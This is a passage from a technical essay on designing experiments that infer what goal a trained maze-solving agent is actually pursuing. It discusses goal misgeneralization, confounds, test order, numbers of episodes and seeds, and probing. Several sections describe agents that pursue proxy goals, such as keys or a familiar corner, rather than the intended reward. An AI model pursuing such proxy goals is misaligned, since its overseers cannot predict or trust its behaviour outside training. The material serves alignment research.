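The inventory also makes it unclear which keys affected the agent's behaviour. The agent's network had no memory, so the inventory icons on the screen were its only record of the keys it held. An agent that responds to the number of keys on the screen would also respond to the ones it has already collected, which is a version of the third reading.

*Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* rebuilt the game with exact numbers. Most training levels had 3 keys and 10 chests, and the test levels had 10 keys and 3 chests. An agent can open at most three chests in either, so a low test score can't be due to less available reward. The agent received a 15 × 15 grid of yes-or-no values instead of a picture, so objects vanishing when the image shrinks can't explain the result either. Standard training still produced agents that over-collected keys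 unless about 10% of the training levels had many keys and few chests. In another game, where the agent had to reach cheese rather than the dish it usually lay on, separating the two in 1% of training levels was enough.

Shah and colleagues found a similar pattern with shields, which protect an agent from monsters and so are useful only while monsters remain. Agents trained on 25-step episodes rarely experienced a world without monsters. When tested on 200-step episodes, in which they often destroyed all the monsters, they collected more shields and fewer apples than agents trained on 200 steps. Agents trained on 100 steps behaved almost the same as those trained on 200.

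### An interaction without a goal for a number

Even the intended goal in the keys-and-chests game creates an interaction between shape and number. If there is plenty of time, the number of chests an agent can open is the smaller of the number of keys and the number of chests. A new group of items is worth however much it raises that number:

| Situation | One key | Four keys | One chest | Four chests | Contrast |
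|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No keys held, four chests elsewhere | 1 | 4 | 0 | 0 | +3 |
| No keys held, one chest elsewhere | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Four keys held, no chests elsewhere | 0 | 0 | 1 | 4 | −3 |

The contrast (keys minus chests) changes from +3 to −3 although the agent wants the same thing throughout, which is to open chests.

An agent that only wants keys would have a contrast of +3 in every row. Training levels with more chests than keys resemble the top row, where the two agents value every group identically. The researcher can therefore tell the agents apart by varying the number of chests elsewhere in the maze.

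It also helps to cross the number of keys with the number of chests. The published tests changed both at once, which covers two of the four cells. With the numbers from the rebuilt game, these are the keys each agent would collect, ignoring accidents:

| Level | Wants open chests | Wants keys |
|---|---|---|
| 3 keys, 3 chests | 3 | 3 |
| 3 keys, 10 chests (training) | 3 | 3 |
| 10 keys, 3 chests (test) | 3 | 10 |
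| 10 keys, 10 chests | 10 | 10 |

When there are seven extra keys, the agent that wants open chests collects seven more if there are ten chests and no more if there are three, so the contrast is 7. For the agent that wants keys, the contrast is zero. In this design, an interaction is evidence for the intended goal, and its absence is evidence for the wrong one.

### What else comes with a larger number

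#### Distance

More items usually means that one of them is closer. Put n items at random places in a corridor of length 1, with the agent at one end. Each item is further away than x with probability 1 − x, so all of them are with probability (1 − x)^n. Adding this up over every x from 0 to 1 gives the expected distance to the nearest item:

∫ (1 − x)^n dx = 1/(n + 1)

On average, a single item is half the corridor's length away, and the nearest of four is a fifth of the length away. In a corridor of 20 squares, those distances are 10 steps and 4 steps. With the discount of 0.95 per step that Brown and Young used, a gem 4 steps away is worth about 36% more than the same gem 10 steps away. The formula for the average distance is different in a maze, but adding an item can never make the nearest one further away. An agent that ignores lines is unaffected by how near they are, so distance alone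 can produce a number effect for gems and none for lines.

An agent that collects every item travels farther when there are more items. The furthest of n items is n/(n + 1) away on average, which is 0.5 for one item and 0.8 for four.

#### Accidents

An agent is also more likely to touch an item by accident when there are more items. If it touches a single item by accident in 20% of episodes, and contacts with different items are independent, it touches at least one of four items in 1 − 0.8⁴ = 59% of episodes. Contacts are probably not independent in a maze. If all four items were in the same dead end, the rate would be closer to 20%, because the agent would tend to touch either several of them or none.

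Suppose an agent deliberately goes to gems in 90% of episodes, however many there are, and never deliberately goes to lines. If accidental contacts are independent, its observed rates are 0.92 for one gem and 0.96 for four, but 0.20 for one line and 0.59 for four. The contrast is −0.35. Number seems to matter for the shape the agent ignores and hardly at all for the one it seeks. Accidental contacts therefore push the rates away from the pattern in the first table, where four lines did no better than one. If the items in that test had been scattered around the maze, equal rates for lines would have been surprising, and the agent might have been avoiding lines.

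#### Pixels

Four items cover four times as many pixels as one, so an agent that responds to the amount of yellow on the screen will seem to respond to number. The agent is also more likely to see at least one item when there are more of them. In the shrunken maze images, lines vanished more often than gems. If items vanish independently, going from one item to four would raise the chance of seeing at least one from 50% to 94% for lines, and from 80% to nearly 100% for gems. An agent that goes to anything it sees would therefore show a larger effect of number for lines than for gems.

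#### Diminishing value

Discounting alone can make each further item worth less than the one before. If an agent collects four gems that are ten steps apart, a discount of 0.95 makes them worth 2.2 times the first gem together, while a discount of 0.999 makes them worth 3.9 times. Agents with the same goal can therefore have different number effects because they were trained with different discounts.

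Value can also fall faster for one shape than for another. Suppose the first gem and the first line are each worth 1, but each additional gem is worth 0.8 times as much as the one before, and each additional line only 0.2 times as much. Four gems are then worth 2.95 and four lines 1.25, so the contrast in value is 1.70. A test with single items would show no preference between the shapes.

Perception can also flatten the curve. According to *A Number Sense as an Emergent Property of the Manipulating Brain* (2020), Krueger found that people's estimates of 20 to 400 objects follow a power function with an exponent of about 0.83, so doubling the number of objects raises the estimate by only about 78%. An agent with similarly compressed estimates would show diminishing returns even if it valued every item equally.

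Testing more than two numbers helps distinguish a goal of a specific number from diminishing value. If the agent's goal is exactly four gems, it should go to six less often than to four. If each extra gem adds less value, the log-odds should keep rising with the number of gems, but by less each time.

### Controls

To separate number from area, a researcher can draw the single gem twice as wide and twice as high, so that it covers as much of the screen as four small ones. But four squares of side 1 have a total outline of 16, while one square of side 2 has an outline of 8. Matching area therefore unbalances the outline, and matching either one changes the size of an item, so it is best to run several versions and check that the effect of number appears in all of them. *The emergence of numerical representations in communicating artificial agents* (2026) uses similar controls. Two networks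 earn reward when one correctly tells the other, the receiver, how many dots an image contains, and the images prevent them from relying on shape, colour, area or perimeter. In some runs the receiver has to find a different image with the same number of dots, so it can't succeed by matching pictures.

To control for distance, the nearest item should be the same number of steps away in every cell. This works for an agent that wants only one gem, but an agent that collects them all still has further to go when there are four. A second version can put the single item where the furthest of the four would be, so that collecting everything takes equally long. As before, invisible items in the same places can be used to measure how often the agent touches an item by accident.

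To detect a pooled or misplaced count, the researcher has to vary the number of gems and the number of lines independently. In these scenes the gems are on one side and the lines on the other. The table gives the number that would govern how strongly each kind of agent is drawn to the gems:

| Scene | Counts gems | Counts all items | Credits the larger count to gems |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 gems, no lines | 4 | 4 | 4 |
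| 1 gem, no lines | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 4 gems, 1 line | 4 | 5 | 4 |
| 1 gem, 4 lines | 1 | 5 | 4 |

The three agents behave identically when only gems are present. Adding lines on the other side reveals their differences, although the lines may also attract the agent or block its way. Repeating the test with four plain obstacles in place of the lines would show how much of the change comes from clutter.

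The last control is whether items vanish when the agent touches them. If gems vanish, the agent faces four, then three, then two, so one episode tests several numbers, and the researcher should record every step. If they persist, the number stays at four. An agent that seeks places with a lot of yellow should stay near persisting gems and leave once most of them have vanished, while an agent that seeks the gems themselves should go on to the next one when the first vanishes. When gems persist, an agent without memory can't tell which ones it has already touched, so its behaviour after the first contact is weak evidence of its goal.

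### Do trained networks represent number?

An agent may complete a whole crossed test without representing number anywhere in its network. For example, it can collect all four gems by going to the nearest one until none is left, which requires no counting.

Some networks develop a sense of number without being trained to. The network in *A Number Sense as an Emergent Property of the Manipulating Brain* learned to classify actions on scenes of up to three objects, and its internal representation arranged images along a line in order of quantity. The order held for up to thirty objects, the most the researchers tested.

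*On Numerosity of Deep Neural Networks* (2020) re-examined a claim by Nasr and colleagues that a network trained only to recognise objects had units tuned to particular numbers. The number of such units fell drastically as test images were added, so many were probably products of a small sample. The paper also found that networks trained directly on number failed when objects were larger or smaller than any in training. *Cognitive Deficit of Deep Learning in Numerosity* (2018) reports that changing the size, shape or colour of the items made a network's number judgements much less accurate. This is a serious problem for a test that crosses shape with number, because an agent might judge the number of gems well and the number of lines badly.

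More recent work has found clear number representations in networks that had to count. In *Minimal Embodiment Enables Efficient Learning of Number Concepts in Robot* (2026), a model of a robot learned to count objects. As the number increased, activity rose steadily in 28.1% of the units examined and fell in 27.3%. Numbers close to each other also had similar representations.

None of these networks was an agent that had simply learned to collect items, so they show what training can produce, not what a gem-collecting agent is likely to have. A researcher could check whether such an agent represents number by training a probe to read the number of gems from its activations. Given what happened to Nasr and colleagues' units, the probe would need many test mazes. These should include lines as well as gems, at sizes the agent never saw in training.

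## Which follow-up experiments tell the readings apart?

Each reading so far has come with its own tests. A researcher with a new agent has only a table of choice rates, doesn't yet know which reading is right, and must decide which tests to run, in what order and how often. The example here is again the yellow object and the corner, because number adds complications.

### What each reading predicts

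Five different agents could produce the worked table, with a rate of 0.90 for a yellow object in the corner and 0.10 in the other three cells:

- Measurement: the agent adds separate values for an object's colour and position, but a strong exit and accidental contact hide the value of one feature alone.
- Conjunctive goal: only a yellow object in the corner has any value for the agent.
- Context-dependent goal: the agent pursues any yellow object when something lies in the corner, and the exit when nothing does.
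- Binding failure: the agent wants yellow things and assumes that any yellow it registers is in the corner.
- Competing drives: yellow things attract the agent, and so does the corner itself, even when it is empty.

The next table gives the result each agent should produce under five manipulations. "Weaker exit" means the researcher has moved the exit away, or otherwise made it less attractive, until an object with one feature can compete with it. An entry marked "shared" also appears in another row of the same column.

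| Reading | Original four scenes, weaker exit | Swapped scene, original exit | No object, weaker exit | Yellow elsewhere, corner further away, weaker exit | Yellow objects in both places |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Measurement | Both partial matches rise above red elsewhere (shared) | Exit (shared) | No pull to the corner (shared) | No change (shared) | Corner object (shared) |
| Conjunctive goal | Three low rates stay equal | Exit (shared) | No pull to the corner (shared) | No change (shared) | Corner object (shared) |
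| Context-dependent goal | Red in the corner rises, objects elsewhere stay low | Yellow object | No pull to the corner (shared) | No change (shared) | No preference |
| Binding failure | Red rises in both places, yellow elsewhere stays low | Red object in the corner | No pull to the corner (shared) | No change (shared) | Corner object (shared) |
| Competing drives | Both partial matches rise above red elsewhere (shared) | Exit (shared) | Goes to the corner | Reaches the yellow object more often | Corner object (shared) |

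Seventeen of the 25 entries are shared between readings, so most single results leave at least two readings open. No single column identifies the measurement reading. Separating it from a conjunctive goal requires a weaker exit, and separating it from competing drives requires an empty maze.

A conjunctive goal produces a distinctive result only in the weaker-exit column, where three rates do not differ. Almost any agent will show the same result if the researcher runs too few episodes or leaves the exit too strong, so it is best to conclude that an agent has a conjunctive goal only after the distinctive results of the other readings have failed to appear.

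The table omits an agent that wants yellow objects but mistakes every object outside the corner for red. This agent matches the conjunctive row in all five columns, so only a test of what it can see, such as one with a larger object, can distinguish the two.

### The order of the tests

#### Scale and competence

The experiments on scale and competence come first because the other results are hard to interpret without them. Weakening the exit in steps shows whether the three low rates separate and whether the contrast in log-odds stays the same.

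The agent's competence needs a separate test, because if the squares outside the corner are harder to reach, an agent may reach yellow objects there less often for that reason alone. In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested a language model, GPT-OSS-20B, on grid mazes. It made a smaller share of optimal moves in larger grids and in grids with more walls. They warn that consistent failure may reflect limited capability rather than the absence of a goal.

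The agent in the worked table usually takes the exit when an object has only one feature, so the researcher can simply put the exit on the squares where the test objects will lie and see whether the agent gets there by a short route. The median path length is worth reporting as well as the mean. Ramanauskas and Şimşek point out that an agent that solves more than half of its mazes and gets stuck in the rest could have a mean of 200 steps and a median of 4.

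Arghal and colleagues also reflected, rotated and transposed their grids, and swapped the start with the goal. None of these changes significantly affected the model's performance. Such changes would be a less suitable competence check for an agent whose goal involves one particular corner, because reflecting the maze also changes which corner the object is in.

#### Visibility and binding

The tests for drives and contexts assume that the agent sees the scene as the researcher does, so the next experiments test visibility and binding. To test visibility, the researcher enlarges the yellow object outside the corner. To test binding, the researcher runs the swapped scene and its control, which has two red objects.

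#### Removing a target and changing distances

An experiment that removes a target needs a matched control. Arghal and colleagues built grids with two equally short paths to the goal and a useless key on one path, then compared them with identical grids without the key. The model picked up the key in 67.3% of runs. It reached the goal in 71.4% of runs with the key and 75.5% without it, which the researchers interpret as the key lowering its success. But with about 100 runs of each kind, the standard error of the difference is about 6 percentage points if the runs are independent, so chance could explain the 4-point gap.

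#### Moving the context cue off the object

The last experiments are context tests, which show whether a yellow object elsewhere attracts the agent when a different object occupies the corner. When there are two yellow objects and the agent prefers the one in the corner, that is evidence against this kind of context-dependent goal only if the agent can see both objects and the corner itself doesn't attract it.

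#### What goes wrong in reverse

Suppose the agent has two drives that add, one towards yellow and one towards the corner, each worth 4.4, while the exit is worth 6.6. Suppose also that the researcher runs the tests in the opposite order. With yellow objects in both places, the agent goes to the corner one in 89% of episodes, so the researcher rules out a context-dependent goal. With no object, the agent goes to the empty corner in only 10% of episodes because the exit is worth more, so the researcher mistakenly rules out a drive towards the corner. In the swapped scene, the agent takes the exit in 82% of episodes, which rules out a binding failure.

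The measurement reading and the conjunctive goal remain. If the researcher weakens the exit last, both partial matches rise above a red object elsewhere, which rules out the conjunctive goal and leaves only the measurement reading. The researcher would then wrongly conclude that the empty corner doesn't attract the agent, because the strong exit had hidden its effect. If the exit had been worth 4.4 less from the start, the agent would have gone to the empty corner in 90% of episodes.

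Running the context test before checking visibility causes a different error. An agent that pursues any yellow object once the corner is occupied should have no preference between two of them. Suppose the one outside the corner disappears from the shrunken image half the time. The agent will go to the corner object whenever the other is missing and half the time when both are visible, which is 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 75% of episodes. It will then look as if it wants yellow objects only in the corner.

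None of the maze studies described earlier ran this whole sequence on one agent, so the argument for this order is based on reasoning like this rather than on past results.

### A worked case

Here is how the sequence might go for the agent in the worked table, with invented results. Moving the exit away changes the choice rates to these:

| | In the corner | Elsewhere |
|---|---|---|
| Yellow | 0.97 | 0.12 |
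| Red | 0.52 | 0.50 |

If the agent added values or drives, it would reach a yellow object elsewhere more often than a red one, but it reaches the red one more often. If it had a conjunctive goal, the three low rates would still be equal. If its goal depended on whether the corner was occupied, it would still ignore red objects elsewhere.

The agent's behavior is consistent with a binding failure. When the exit is poor and no yellow is visible, the agent goes to a red object about half the time because it has no better option. When a yellow object lies elsewhere, the agent's recorded paths lead to the empty corner, even though the yellow object is clearly visible in its image and it can reach that part of the maze when the exit is there.

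The researcher now restores the original exit and runs the swapped scene, with a red object in the corner and a yellow one elsewhere. An agent with a conjunctive goal should reach the red object in 10% of episodes, by accident, and an agent with this binding failure should reach it in 90%. The agent reaches it in 17 of 20 episodes. The ratio of the probabilities of that result is

(0.9¹⁷ × 0.1³) / (0.1¹⁷ × 0.9³) = 9¹⁴

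or about 23 trillion to one in favour of the binding failure. In the control with two red objects, the agent reaches the corner one in 2 of 20 episodes, so it doesn't simply like the corner.

### Why 9¹⁴ overstates the evidence

The ratio only measures how well two exact rates account for the data relative to each other, so it can favour a rate that fits badly. *Bayesian inference for psychology. Part I* gives an extreme example in which one hypothesis sets an event's probability at 0.10 and the other says it is lower, with all lower values equally likely. If the event happens 20 times out of 20, the data favour 0.10 by 21 to 1, although 0.10 is a terrible account of them.

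The problem is worst when both hypotheses are wrong by about the same amount. Suppose the agent goes to the red object in half of the episodes. Each approach multiplies the odds for the binding failure by 9 and each non-approach divides them by 9, so the odds depend on the difference between the two counts, which is rarely exactly zero. After 20 episodes, the odds have about a 50% chance of being at least 6,561 to 1 for one hypothesis or the other. After 100 episodes, they have about a 48% chance of being at least 43 million to 1. More data from such an agent therefore tend to make the researcher more confident in one of two wrong hypotheses.

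*Inconsistency of Bayesian Inference for Misspecified Linear Models* (2014) analyses almost the same case, where the models allow only the rates 0.2 and 0.8, and finds that someone who trusted the calculation could become strongly convinced of one of two equally bad models. *The good, the bad, and the ugly* (2018) uses this effect to explain why methods for reconstructing the family trees of species give some trees probabilities that are far too high. *When are Bayesian model probabilities overconfident?* (2020) documents similar overconfidence in macroeconomics and neuroscience, where one model received nearly all the probability even though other measures of fit did not differ much.

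A simple protection is to add a third hypothesis under which the rate could be anything from 0 to 1. A result of 17 approaches in 20 episodes is only about 4 times as likely under a rate of 0.90 as under this open hypothesis. A result of 12 in 20 would be more than 100 times as likely under the open hypothesis as under 0.90, although it would still be 6,561 times as likely under 0.90 as under 0.10. So the 17 approaches are overwhelming evidence against a rate of 0.10 but only mild evidence for 0.90 in particular.

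The agent may also mix the two kinds of behaviour. If it misplaces yellow in a fraction w of episodes and otherwise acts on a conjunctive goal, its rate in the swapped scene is 0.10 + 0.80w. The 95% confidence interval for 17 out of 20 is about 0.62 to 0.97, which allows any w from about 0.65 to 1. The data are therefore compatible with an agent that binds correctly in a third of episodes.

The formula also treats the 20 episodes as independent. If they came from five mazes, and the agent did the same thing every time in a given maze, there would be only about five independent observations. If it approached in four of the five, the odds would be 9³, or 729 to 1.

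### How many episodes

The interaction contrast combines four choice rates, so its error combines theirs. *Regression-based causal inference with factorial experiments* estimates the variance of a contrast by adding up the variances of the cells, each divided by the number of observations in it. For choice rates, each cell contributes p(1 − p)/n, where n is the number of episodes. In log-odds, it contributes approximately 1/(n·p(1 − p)). With 1,000 episodes per cell, the standard errors are:

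| Choice rates in the four cells | Standard error in rates | Standard error in log-odds |
|---|---|---|
| All near 0.50 | 0.03 | 0.13 |
| 0.90, 0.10, 0.10, 0.10 | 0.02 | 0.21 |
| All near 0.01 | 0.006 | 0.64 |

As rates approach 0 or 1, the estimated contrast becomes more precise on the rate scale but much less precise on the log-odds scale. This is another reason to move the cell rates away from 0 before testing whether values add.

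To have an 80% chance of detecting a contrast of 0.5 in log-odds at the usual 5% level, a researcher needs about 500 episodes per cell if the rates are near 0.50 and about 1,400 if they are near 0.10. Halving the standard error takes four times as many episodes. Using the same mazes in all four cells usually helps, because a hard maze then lowers all four rates and much of its effect cancels out. The episodes should still cover many mazes, since repeats of one maze may add little.

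### How many seeds

Running more episodes only makes the measurement of one agent more precise. A claim that a training method produces conjunctive goals is about all the agents the method could produce, and each training seed provides one of them.

If the contrast varies between seeds with a standard deviation of 0.30, and a researcher can run 5,000 episodes per cell across all agents, then five agents with 1,000 episodes each give a standard error of 0.13 for the average contrast. Fifty agents with 100 episodes each give 0.04. Running ten times as many episodes on the five agents would leave their standard error at 0.13.

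Small samples of seeds also miss rare agents. If five agents out of five have the same goal, up to 45% of training runs could still produce a different one, at 95% confidence. If 100 out of 100 have the same goal, up to 3% could. Of the 512 agents that Ramanauskas and Şimşek trained, only one strongly preferred a white gem to a yellow line. If a kind of agent occurs once in 500 runs, it would take about 1,500 seeds to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one.

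Research on agents' performance has the same problem. *How Many Random Seeds?* (Colas, Sigaud and Oudeyer, 2018) explains how to choose the number of seeds from the error rates a researcher will accept, and shows that estimates of those error rates become inaccurate when the data violate the test's assumptions. A mixture of agents with contrasts of +0.80 and −0.80 would badly violate the usual assumption of a normal distribution.

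According to *Position* (2024), which examines benchmarks in reinforcement learning, finding significant differences between algorithms could take hundreds to thousands of seeds, while highly cited papers often use one, three or five. *Deep Reinforcement Learning at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice* (2021) recommends reporting intervals instead of single averages when runs are few, and using the interquartile mean, which leaves out the best and worst quarters of the scores. That mean makes sense for comparing performance, but in a study of goals it could discard the agents whose goals are unusual.

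### Choosing scenes where the goals disagree

A test scene is useful only if the candidate goals lead to different behaviour in it. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* formalises this idea. A level can distinguish a proxy goal from the true one if some policy that is optimal for the proxy falls short of the best possible return on the true goal by more than a chosen margin.

If two equally short routes lead to the yellow object and only one passes through the corner, an agent that wants only yellow things may take either, so its route is weak evidence about its goal. A better test makes every good route to one target differ from every good route to the other, for instance by putting the targets on separate branches of the maze.

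Researchers can search for such scenes systematically. They write each candidate goal as a simulated agent, run all the simulations on many possible scenes and keep the scenes where the predictions differ most. Ghose, Gitelson and colleagues (2026), in *Robots Influencing Humans to Reveal their Goals during Collaboration and Competition*, use a measure of this disagreement for a robot that tries to work out what a person is doing. For a state s and candidate goals numbered 1 to n, it is

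M(s) = sum over all pairs i < j of D(pᵢ, pⱼ)

where pᵢ gives the probability of each possible next move under goal i, and D is a distance between two sets of probabilities. In cooking and hide-and-seek tasks, a robot that steered people towards states with high M inferred their goals earlier and more accurately than the baseline methods did. A researcher with a maze agent has an easier job than the robot, because the researcher can simply start the agent in the right square.

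A crude version of M for the table of predictions is the number of pairs of readings that disagree. Of the ten pairs, none disagree in the original four scenes, nine disagree once the exit is weaker, seven disagree in the swapped scene, and four disagree in each of the other three columns. This is another reason to start with the exit.

Choosing scenes this way doesn't bias the result towards a preferred reading. *Mapping nonlinear receptive field structure in primate retina at single cone resolution* compares two models of nerve cells on the 20% of images where their predictions differ most. It explains that this selection favours neither model because it ignores how well they fit the data. *Controversial stimuli* (2019) makes the stronger claim that when two vision models classify an image differently, a person's response to it must count against at least one model, since it can't agree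 with both.

The method can also overturn earlier conclusions. *Toward 'Computational-Rationality' Approaches to Arbitrating Models of Cognition* simulated four models of how people judge their own confidence, then tested people only in the conditions where the models' predictions differed most. It found differences between two models that earlier work had treated as equivalent.

When the search is applied to agents, the scenes with the most disagreement may be strange ones where the real agent can't act competently, so each scene needs a competence check. The search also covers only the goals on the researcher's list. Ghose and colleagues assume that this list is fixed and that a person never changes goals during a task. An agent whose goal depends on its own position could break the second assumption partway through an episode.

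### What behaviour can prove about new situations

Bellot and colleagues prove limits on what anyone could learn from an agent's behaviour, even with unlimited data from its training environment. They assume the agent has an internal model of cause and effect and takes the action that is best according to this model. They also assume the agent is "grounded", meaning its beliefs about the effects of its actions match the real effects in the training environment. They then ask whether an observer can rule out any action in a new environment where some variable is fixed at the value z.

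Call the two actions d and d*, and let Y be 1 if an action succeeds and 0 if it fails. In the simplest case, the agent's expected success with d exceeds its expected success with d*, by its own reckoning, by at least

P_d(z, Y = 1) + P_d*(z, Y = 0) − 1

The first term is how often z occurs and d succeeds in the training environment, and the second is how often z occurs and d* fails there. If the total is positive, the observer can rule out d*. If no pair of actions gives a positive total, the observer can't rule out any action, because for any two actions, the first is better under one internal model that fits all the data, and the second is better under another that fits equally well.

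For the maze agent, let z be "the object lies outside the corner", d be going to the object and d* be taking the exit. Suppose that going to the object always succeeds and taking the exit always fails. If the object lay outside the corner in a fraction q of training episodes, the formula gives q + q − 1 = 2q − 1. In the worked example q is 0, so the formula gives −1, its lowest possible value, and training behaviour cannot be used to predict what the agent will prefer when the object lies outside the corner.

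Even q = 0.3 gives −0.4, which is not enough to rule out the exit. This is surprising, but the agent may believe that a hidden factor determined both where the object was and whether reaching it was rewarded. If so, it may expect a different result when a researcher puts the object there deliberately.

Bellot and colleagues also prove that the limits tighten if the agent is grounded in several environments. If the agent knows that something has changed but not how, we can't rule anything out.

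The hardest case, and the one that matters most for an interaction, is when the agent's goal is unknown. If the agent has adopted a proxy for the observed reward, and the observer assumes nothing about how the two relate, the agent's behaviour gives the observer no information about what it will do in new situations. An assumption about the relationship helps a little. In one example, a medical AI chooses between two treatments. When the observer knows the AI's goal, the lower limits on its preference for each treatment over the other are −0.4 and −0.8. If the observer assumes only that the AI's own idea of health agrees with a healthy test result at least 90% of the time, the limits are −0.64 and −0.82. Neither treatment can be ruled out in either case.

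Extra episodes from the training environment can't settle which reading is right, however many there are. A test scene is more useful because it shows directly what the agent prefers in that scene. To predict the agent's preferences in other scenes, the researcher has to assume something about how the scenes are connected, for example that the values of colour and position add in log-odds. The researcher should state that assumption and check it on scenes that weren't used to choose the reading. Testing an agent in a scene also doesn't ground the agent in that scene. An agent with fixed weights learns nothing during a test and may have false beliefs about the scene, as happens in a binding failure.

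The outlook is more hopeful for researchers who can design the environments. Arghal and colleagues cite a 2016 paper by Amin and Singh, which found that experiments in designed environments can in principle identify an agent's goal. This result assumes that the agent sees everything, acts optimally and generalises perfectly. Small maze agents don't meet these assumptions, since they lose objects in shrunken images and sometimes get stuck.

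### What evidence from inside the network adds

Looking inside the network is most useful where two agents behave identically. The agent that treats every object outside the corner as red matches an agent with a conjunctive goal in every column of the table. A probe on the network's activations could distinguish them by showing whether the colour of an object outside the corner can still be decoded from the last layer before the agent chooses a move.

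Arghal and colleagues used probes to reconstruct the maze as a language model represented it. They found that the model had a rough map of its own position and the goal's, and that its moves were broadly consistent with that map. Researchers can therefore judge an agent's moves against its own map instead of the real maze. If the reconstructed map puts the yellow object in the corner when it lies elsewhere, walking to the empty corner is competent pursuit of yellow with a wrong map. If the map is right, a binding failure is an unlikely explanation for walking there.

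The evidence has limits, though. *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* (2025) reports training up to 1,000 small networks, each on one of two classification tasks, and then training linear and nonlinear classifiers to identify each network's task from its weights. Both kinds failed. The paper's explanation is that a goal can take so many forms in a network that most pairs of goals become indistinguishable.

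That conclusion seems too strong, because the experiment used raw weights, and two networks can compute the same thing with quite different weights. Probing activations is easier, because it compares one network's responses to different scenes. But the result is a good reason not to expect to read a goal off a network. It is safer to use internal evidence for narrower questions, such as whether colour information survives to the last layer, and to confirm the answer by changing that information and seeing whether the agent's choices change, as researchers did with the maze network's cheese channels.

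### What retraining can show

Another option is to train new agents on levels where colour and position vary independently. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* did something close to this in a maze where the cheese was usually in the top-left corner. With standard training, agents kept heading for the corner unless the cheese was elsewhere in about 10% of the training levels. That share fell to only 1% with methods that concentrate training on levels where the agent falls furthest short of the best possible score.

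The researchers also tested agents on 122 levels with the same walls and starting point but the cheese in different places. Agents reached the cheese in more of these places when more of the training levels had it away from the corner, or when the training method was more advanced. Position therefore lost its influence gradually, which a single comparison between the corner and elsewhere would have missed.

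An experiment like this can show that the link between the two features in training caused the interaction. It can also show that the network can find yellow objects outside the corner, which makes a basic visual limitation less likely. If the interaction persists in agents that earned reward for yellow objects everywhere, the mazes or the scoring may be responsible.

Retraining can't show what the original agent was pursuing. Suppose the retrained agents go to yellow objects in 90% of episodes, wherever the objects are. The original agent could still have been any of the five in the table, because the new training would have rewarded agents for seeing yellow correctly, for dropping a drive towards the corner and for valuing yellow on its own. Continuing to train the original agent has the same drawback, since the training may change the goal the researcher is trying to identify.

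Retraining is more useful for checking the tests. A researcher can train three groups of agents on all four kinds of scene, rewarding the first only for yellow objects in the corner, the second for yellow objects anywhere, and the third according to whether the corner is occupied. Running the full sequence of tests on these agents shows how often it recovers the intended goal. Some agents may learn a different goal, so a wrong answer could come from either the tests or the training, and it would take many seeds to find out which.
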